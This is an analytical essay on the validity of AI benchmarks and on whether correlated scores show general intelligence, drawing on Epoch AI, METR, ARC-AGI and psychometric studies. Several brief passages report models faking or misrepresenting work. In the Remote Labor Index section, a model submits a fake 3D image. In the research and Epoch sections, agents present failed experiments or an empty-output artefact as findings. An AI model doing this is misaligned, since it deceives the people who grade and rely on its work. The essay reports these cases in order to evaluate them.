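Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, partly because giving fifty tests to a model is much easier than giving them to a person. But someone who has to act on a score usually needs an argument like Kane's, because even a good measure of reasoning may not predict success at a particular job.

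### What benchmark builders do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the builders of language model benchmarks deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

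About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition.

Many benchmarks also reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The review reports in its results section that 42.6% of the benchmarks took data from existing benchmarks, but in its recommendations it gives 38.2% for benchmarks and human exams combined. The two figures can't both be right, since the combined share can't be smaller than the share for benchmarks alone, but the true figure is probably around two in five or higher. Reuse limits what a score can show. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that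 keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two specialists reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out everything since 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it doesn't show how good the newest benchmarks are.

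Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, as an example of a fairly good benchmark. Its builders said they wanted to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, wrote new word problems for the purpose and marked an answer correct if it gave the right number. But a model can fail because it misreads the question, makes an arithmetic mistake or reasons badly, and the total score doesn't separate these causes. The builders gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic mistakes. Bean and colleagues would rather have the benchmark handle the arithmetic, by letting models answer with an expression such as 17 × 24 that the scoring software works out. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning.

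### Why a finite test can't stand for ability in general

Clearer definitions would help with claims about school mathematics, but claims about general ability have a deeper problem. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI researchers had treated a few influential benchmarks, such as ImageNet, rather like the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave the paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world. Grover walks through its rooms of oddly sorted objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

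Every benchmark is a finite set of items chosen by particular people at a particular time for particular reasons. For its score to estimate general ability, the items would have to be a fair sample of all the tasks that call for intelligence. Nobody can draw such a sample, because there is no list of those tasks and no agreed way to divide them into kinds. Adding more items from the same pool makes the score a better estimate of performance on that pool, but it doesn't broaden the range of tasks the pool covers.

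In ImageNet, models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, its organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the test harder. That was a reasonable way to test fine distinctions, but it made dog breeds 9% of the categories, and telling breeds apart is a much smaller part of vision than that.

One objection is that people often draw general conclusions from finite tests. An employer may infer a lot from one difficult exam, and is often right, because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. This does not settle whether a general factor in AI scores would justify the same inference about models. If it did, a finite test could support a broad claim without containing every kind of task.

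Two researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discussed on its podcast whether anyone could build a benchmark for general intelligence. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, thinks someone could combine a great many benchmarks at great expense. It is harder to establish whether success at one task is strong evidence of success at a very different one. Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests secret, perhaps one of routine office work and one of video games, and checking whether models improve on both at the same time. Even then, a developer might happen to have trained its model on something very similar to one of the tests. Adamczewski, the other researcher, doubts that generalization is a single thing, since a model that learns a new video game may still be bad at office administration.

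The museum argument is very strong against calling a single score a measure of general intelligence. It is weaker against a varied set of secret tests, because researchers could measure how far success carries over from one test to another instead of assuming it.

### GPQA Diamond and "PhD-level science"

GPQA Diamond shows how a claim about a score can become broader as people repeat it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions, and other experts checked them. The questions were also tested on scientists from other fields, to confirm that a physicist, for example, would find the chemistry hard even with web access. People often describe the leading models' high scores on these questions as "PhD-level science".

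Burnham defends the narrower claim that a high score on GPQA Diamond means a model can answer similar questions, unless it trained on the test itself. These questions are self-contained, graduate-level science problems that require an expert. The evidence for this claim is good, since GPT-6 Astra does well on GPQA Diamond and also solved nearly all of the harder, unpublished physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*.

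The wider claim, about science, fails because "PhD-level" describes who can answer the questions, but when applied to science it suggests the work that people with PhDs do. That work includes choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it, getting the equipment or code to work and noticing when a result looks wrong. GPQA provides the question, the necessary information and a list of possible answers.

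A high score would still be decent evidence of a person's research ability, because people usually learn this much chemistry during years of training that also teaches them to do research. Language models learn it mostly from text. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the link between answering questions and doing research is part of the nomological network for humans, and researchers have to test whether it also holds for models.

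Adamczewski has more sympathy than Burnham for people who expected more. If told in 2020 that AI would answer questions like these, Adamczewski would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models scored 50%. Burnham thinks the benchmark was never going to measure those effects. Adamczewski admits having been naive, but sees a recurring pattern in which people design a test to capture something broad, models do very well on it, and the expected usefulness doesn't follow. They disagree mainly about how much a careful reader can infer. Both think a model that passes a benchmark can do very similar tasks, but Adamczewski points out that nobody can say exactly what counts as very similar.

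The same problem affects GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, whose name suggests that it measures the value of a whole economy. In each self-contained task, the model receives the documents it needs and usually returns a single file. Burnham thinks a very high score would show that workers can hand such tasks to AI, and compares them to fixing small software bugs. AI now does much of that bug fixing, which has changed programmers' working days but hasn't automated their profession.

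### Automatic tests and software maintainers

Programming is a good field for comparing scores with real work, because open-source projects already have maintainers who judge the quality of proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the project's main code. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests instead. According to Epoch AI, one set checks that the problem is fixed and another checks that the rest of the software still works.

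METR (2026), which evaluates what AI agents can do, asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would in real life. The fixes were for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

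The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in their standards, so expecting models to reach 100% would be unfair. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would count as reaching 50% of the human level.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for differences between maintainers, they would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others had real errors that the automatic tests missed, because they broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

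METR helped the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require. But the models had only one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The fixes were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks.

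OpenAI had found the opposite fault in the same benchmark, where some tests reject correct fixes because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI examined tasks that a model often failed and METR mostly examined fixes that had passed. METR also had maintainers look at 31 failed fixes for 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of those tasks. For the models METR studied, the tests were probably too lenient more often than too strict.

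Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistake. By June 2026, Towards AI's *TAI #209* put Claude Fable 5 at 95% on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks may cap legitimate scores at about 84%, so memorised details may account for part of that result. METR's evidence that the gap was growing is also weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

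### Open-ended research

Fixing software has a clear purpose, but part of research is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do such work, using what it calls shadow evaluations. It took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the structure and control of the "personas" a language model can adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character.

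For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It then submitted a paper, which an author of the original study graded as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got a 2 ("reject") and the other got a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering very well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Before the results came out, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

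The agents mostly failed in judgement. They dropped ambitious ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A separate AI reviewer raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. It isn't clear how good the reviewer was, though, because both papers were poor and it might have rejected a good one too.

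Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. But the grades weren't close to acceptance, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced similar failures. Agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed target, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. On such tasks someone has already decided what to improve and how to measure it, so a high score doesn't measure the part of research that these agents did worst.

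### Ordinary work at a research organisation

Newer models have the same difficulty with some ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

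The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But they may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

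In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors of both models and on four other models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index may well have ranked them correctly, but a ranking can only show that a model is better than the others, not that it is good enough for a particular job. The standard reflects one organisation's tastes, so other employers might accept work that Epoch would send back.

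### Which gaps have narrowed

The clearest improvement is on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Human graders compare a model's work with work the client accepted, and judge whether the client would probably have been satisfied. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 got the highest score, while Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.3% and GPT-5.5 got 6.3%.

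Some of the rise may come from the test setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the organisers now run each model with the strongest available agent software for its family. They still rely on human graders, because an AI judge that can't operate design software may miss a fake. GPT-5.5 once submitted a 3D image that a grader could identify as fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes in it. The best model still failed about five out of six projects.

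Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October 2026, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The models still did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

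Models have improved even more at precisely specified programming. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Adamczewski helped develop, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can run the original but can't see its code. Models have rebuilt a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines, a job that Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The model can check its work against the original at any time, which neither agent in the research experiments could do.

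## Whether correlated scores reveal general intelligence

The best argument for inferring general intelligence from benchmarks is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

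A model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics fairly well, whereas the correlation between categories should be close to zero if each benchmark measured a separate skill. This is a partial answer to the objection that no finite test can contain every kind of task.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same methods to language models.

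### A one-factor model

The simplest statistical version of Spearman's idea is a one-factor model:

x(m, b) = λ(b) · g(m) + e(m, b)

- x(m, b) is the score of AI model m on benchmark b, rescaled so that the average across models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- g(m) is the model's position on the general factor, rescaled in the same way.
- λ(b) is the benchmark's loading, which describes how strongly scores on it depend on the factor.
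- e(m, b) is everything else, including skills that only this benchmark needs, faulty items and luck.

If the parts of two benchmarks' scores that g doesn't explain are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between the benchmarks is the product of their loadings on g. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and g would account for 81% (0.9²) of the variance in scores on the first and 64% (0.8²) on the second.

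Data can refute the claim that a single factor explains the correlations between benchmark scores. Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, and a one-factor model has to reproduce all of them with 12 loadings, one per benchmark. If the coding benchmarks correlate with each other more than their loadings predict, for example, one factor isn't enough.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't reveal what g is. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of scores from g as a real capacity that makes the scores rise together. Some psychologists accept g as a summary but deny that it is such a capacity. On one theory of this kind, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, mental tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them.

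### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a related method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Benchmarks stop being useful and new ones replace them, so models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely been tested on the same ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index links benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them.

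Suppose an older model scored 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a newer model took only the hard one and scored 60%. The older model's results show how much harder the hard benchmark is. Epoch can then estimate that the newer model would have scored well above 80% on the easy one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score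 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

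The formula gives every model a single capability number whether or not AI has a single general capability. The evidence for a general capability is how well that number predicts a model's scores on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written when the index had 39 benchmarks, found that it predicted them very well, though not perfectly. Epoch also publishes indices for particular subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores higher on the mathematics index than on the general one does better on mathematics benchmarks than on others.

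### A general factor in 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, psychology researchers Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested directly for a general factor. They started with 3,862 models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591.

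They used 12 tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best fits a short description, Winogrande involves working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems discussed earlier. The other nine came from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and covered subjects such as European history, health and algebra.

All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Part of the difference may come from test length. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and scores on longer tests contain less of the random error that weakens correlations. But even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

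Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor, but the scores did not fit the structure they had expected. They had predicted four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only a general factor fitted poorly. The model that worked had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They arrived at it after seeing the data, so it needs to be confirmed on other AI models and tests.

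The tests were also fairly similar. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and all except GSM8K were multiple-choice. A model that handled MMLU's format well would have gained on nine of the 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have made the factor look stronger. But they point out that verbal tests given to people are also similar, yet correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

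### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Achievement is what someone has already learned to do, while intelligence, as they use the term, includes handling new tasks.

Correlated scores can't distinguish general intelligence from better training across many subjects. Pupils at a good school may beat pupils at a bad one in history, chemistry and French because they had better teaching in all three. Marks from both schools would then show a general factor even if the two groups were equally quick to learn. Similarly, a developer with more and better training data could raise a language model's scores on all 12 tests.

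The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised the issue in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson's builders had designed it for that quiz, and Detterman expected it to do badly on reasoning tests. He proposed that experts in human intelligence write new tests for computers. In a harder version of the challenge, builders could not add data or algorithms to suit those tests. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models partly meet this standard, because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. But the tests Ilić and Gignac used were public, and Gignac has argued elsewhere that there may be more evidence for achievement than for intelligence.

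### How release date can create a general factor

Two abilities can also correlate without having anything to do with each other. Suppose developers improve coding and translation every year, using separate teams and separate training data, so that progress in one does nothing for the other. Each score has a part that depends on the release date, T, and a part of its own:

coding = T + a

translation = T + b

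Let T have a variance of 4 across the models, and let a and b each have a variance of 1 and be unrelated to T and to each other. Each score then has a variance of 5. The two scores share only T, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is

r = 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8

If researchers subtract T from both scores, only a and b remain, and the correlation is zero. Among models released on the same day, the model that codes best would be no more likely than any other to translate well. Yet if all the benchmarks in a study followed this pattern, a one-factor model would fit perfectly, and the factor, which would just be the release date, would account for 80% of the variance.

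Epoch warns that its correlations depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. One benchmark in its collection includes scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer removed the effect of date from real scores by subtracting a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, this lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the share of variance on the main dimension from 90% to 77%. In the invented example, the correlation would have fallen to zero, so steady progress over time probably explains only a small part of the correlation here. Ilić and Gignac's result also suggests this, because half of the models in their larger starting sample were less than about five months old, which left little time for such a trend.

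Nineteen models is a small sample, and the correlation may be getting weaker. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 between scores on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The average was 0.43 among models released from September 2024 onwards, which could mean that developers had begun to specialise. But this last group had only four models, too few to establish a change.

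### Kearns's model and the role of size

Model size, like release date, could raise many scores together. Larger models usually do better at most tasks, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

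Kearns studied the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes logic, sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between parts was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which has several capabilities instead of one factor and lets size affect each of them:

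capability k of model m = w(k) · log n(m) + u(m, k)

transformed score of m on b = Σ L(b, k) · (capability k of m) + e(m, b)

Here n(m) is the number of parameters, w(k) is the effect of size on capability k, and u(m, k) is the part of capability k that size doesn't explain. L(b, k) is the loading of benchmark b on capability k, the sum runs over five capabilities, and e(m, b) is error specific to the benchmark. Kearns transforms the scores because they follow an S-shaped curve, as in Epoch's formula, and because models can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly.

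In an ordinary factor model of the same data, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the benchmarks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by leaving out size. The results only partly support this. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably broke up the dominant factor. Kearns's model also allows the capabilities to correlate with one another, and those correlations could still reflect some general ability.

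Kearns tested the model on unseen benchmarks by leaving out one of the 19 parts at a time, estimating every AI model's capabilities from the other 18, and then using the lowest 80% of scores on the missing part to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that doesn't account for benchmark-specific error and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone.

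Kearns's model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 parts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between the two averages came from a single part, which tested the order of events. The "unseen" benchmarks were also multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the estimates would predict success at programming or office work. The poor predictions from size alone are more informative, because they suggest that the scores reflect a good deal about ability that size doesn't capture.

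General ability could be real even if size did account for the whole factor. If enlarging a model makes it better at logic, sarcasm and object tracking without separate work on each, then size causes something general. So it matters whether developers get those improvements together or have to work on each one.

### One ability or many separate improvements

Epoch poses the same question by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do that work.

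The coding and translation example describes a contingent world, but controlling for release date wouldn't always reveal one. A rich company might buy good training data for 20 subjects, while a poorer company releasing a model on the same day could afford little for any of them. Their scores would correlate across subjects even with the release date held constant, so Krakauer's result doesn't rule out the contingent explanation.

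Epoch found some evidence for this explanation in its data. The general dimension accounted for about half the variance, and a much smaller second dimension distinguished models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named the second dimension "Claudiness" because the top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. This evidence is weak because the second dimension was only borderline significant. Epoch thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data are better evidence that they have to pay for each improvement.

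Other results suggest that abilities do carry over. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. On MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

Skills probably transfer readily to similar tasks and less reliably to distant ones. A high general score would then be a good guide to how a model performs on tasks like those developers train for, but a poor guide to how it performs on an unusual job that no model has been prepared for.

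### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he would not count a high general score as intelligence even if it predicted performance everywhere. As Krakauer summarises his 2019 argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Suppose two systems play a card game equally well, but one learned it in ten games and the other in ten million. If they began with the same knowledge, the one that needed ten games is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but a test of how well they play would score them equally.

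A fair comparison also requires tasks that depend on little prior knowledge. The first two versions of ARC-AGI therefore use coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people without special knowledge. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

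ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games that have no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes 135 of these games, some public and some secret. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic ideas that almost everyone has.

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. It counted the actions each person took on each level, and used the median among those who finished the level as the human baseline. People who gave up don't count towards the baseline, so it is probably a slightly harder target than the performance of an average player.

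### How quickly the ARC-AGI scores rose

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). That December, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model it had verified, at 37.6%. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3 three months later, ARC-AGI-2 was nearly saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

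Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from below 1% to above 80% in about eight months. In the months after the benchmark's launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the standard setup, without the help of an adapted one.

ARC Prize also found that, on the adapted setup, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought a model might solve a game but need much more exploration than a person. Instead, once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as people do.

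### What the rises show on Chollet's terms

The action count is much closer to Chollet's definition than an ordinary score is, because it measures how much experience a player needs inside the game. But it doesn't include the experience a model had before the test. A developer might have trained its model on thousands of invented games with similar controls, goals and hidden rules. The model would then start each new game with a lot of relevant practice and need few actions, which would make it look like a more efficient learner than it is.

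Claude Opus 5 made a large jump on ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success, and it suits games well because success is easy to check. Human players aren't untrained either, and some have played video games for years. But researchers can ask people what they have played, while developers mostly keep their training data secret.

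Practice on similar games is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra also solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, which have little in common with ARC-AGI-3. The secret games were also new to the models, so practice would have helped only if they could apply it to rules they hadn't seen. That is a form of generalization that models of early 2026 could barely manage in these games.

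On Chollet's terms, the rising scores are good evidence that models now learn small, rule-governed games quickly, but weaker evidence that they learn efficiently in general, because the total amount of practice is unknown. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal, which is rarely true of a new job.

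### Learning through repeated play

EBR-bench, Epoch's test of learning from experience, uses one long game instead of many short ones. Models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play this part once, and can complete up to 21 objectives. A model usually gets ten playthroughs and keeps notes as it goes. Its score is the better of the last two.

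The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored higher than older ones only because they started higher. The models tried few of the available card decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue, the game's version of damage, per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and about 3.5 for random play. Even a written strategy guide gained the models only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more.

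Models have since begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it has only two games and must do its best immediately. In July, models scored about the same or worse with practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were completing two or three more.

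GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret. Epoch AI reported in October that the model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had also exploited the card, while earlier models had used it without seeing its full potential. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to test planning and fatigue management, not the discovery of a single trick. Astra may have found the trick through practice, which would be a useful kind of learning, or it may have seen the trick as soon as it read the cards, in which case the perfect scores reflect reasoning it could already do.

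Leading models now score above the median human on average and sometimes match the best human. But Epoch recruited only 15 people, through the benchmark creators' contacts, and two dropped out early. It also measured people's learning differently, by comparing their first two games with their last two, so their gains aren't directly comparable with the models'.

Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch in July, concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but probably underestimates what models can do. The models' notes were often contradictory or full of irrelevant anecdotes, and the auditors suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. Playing the game doesn't change the model itself, so without its notes or the software's summaries of earlier play, it would begin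 its tenth game with no more information than it had in its first.

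## How experts judge a model by using it in their own work

All the benchmarks described so far, including the board game, fix their tasks and scoring rule in advance. Experts who try a model in their own work choose a problem themselves, prompt the model, ask follow-up questions, judge the answers and decide what to tell other people. These steps can reveal things that a benchmark misses, but each can also introduce errors.

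### The steps in one example

In *The QMA Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking helped with a proof about quantum computing that he was writing with Freek Witteveen. He published the prompts, so readers can follow every step. The proof involved a matrix (a square table of numbers) that changed with a parameter θ. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that its largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from the matrix, couldn't start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for long.

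This obstacle came up in the middle of a proof, and nobody had rewritten it as an exam question. Few benchmarks contain problems like that. But Aaronson was fairly sure that he and Witteveen could have solved it themselves in a week or two. Experts tend to give models the problems they think a model might help with, so their success rate is weak evidence of how well models handle research problems in general.

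In his first prompt, he asked a simpler question about rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials, and he introduced the matrix only in the third. In a later prompt, he cited a recent paper by Witteveen and a colleague. Experts can give a model context that a benchmark writer wouldn't have, but breaking a problem into good questions is already part of the mathematics, and a beginner couldn't have written these prompts.

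The early answers were wrong. Aaronson objected that one of them contradicted the recent paper, and then that the size of the matrix had to matter. Only after the eighth prompt did the model suggest a function that worked:

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

Here E(θ) is the matrix, I is the identity matrix and the λᵢ(θ) are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.999 adds 1,000 to the sum, which becomes very large as the largest eigenvalue approaches 1. The sum is also a rational function of limited complexity, which restricts how it can behave.

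A benchmark that allows only one answer counts a wrong first attempt as a failure, even if the model could have corrected it after an objection. Experts who ask follow-up questions can see whether a model can use a correction, which matters a great deal in practice. But each objection also steers the model away from a wrong path, which makes it harder to tell how much the expert and the model each contributed.

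Ernest Ryu, who studies optimisation at UCLA, relied on follow-ups even more. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ryu asked ChatGPT to prove that a 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on an answer. The model kept producing faulty proofs, but some steps before the errors were correct, and Ryu put those into new prompts. Proving a simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

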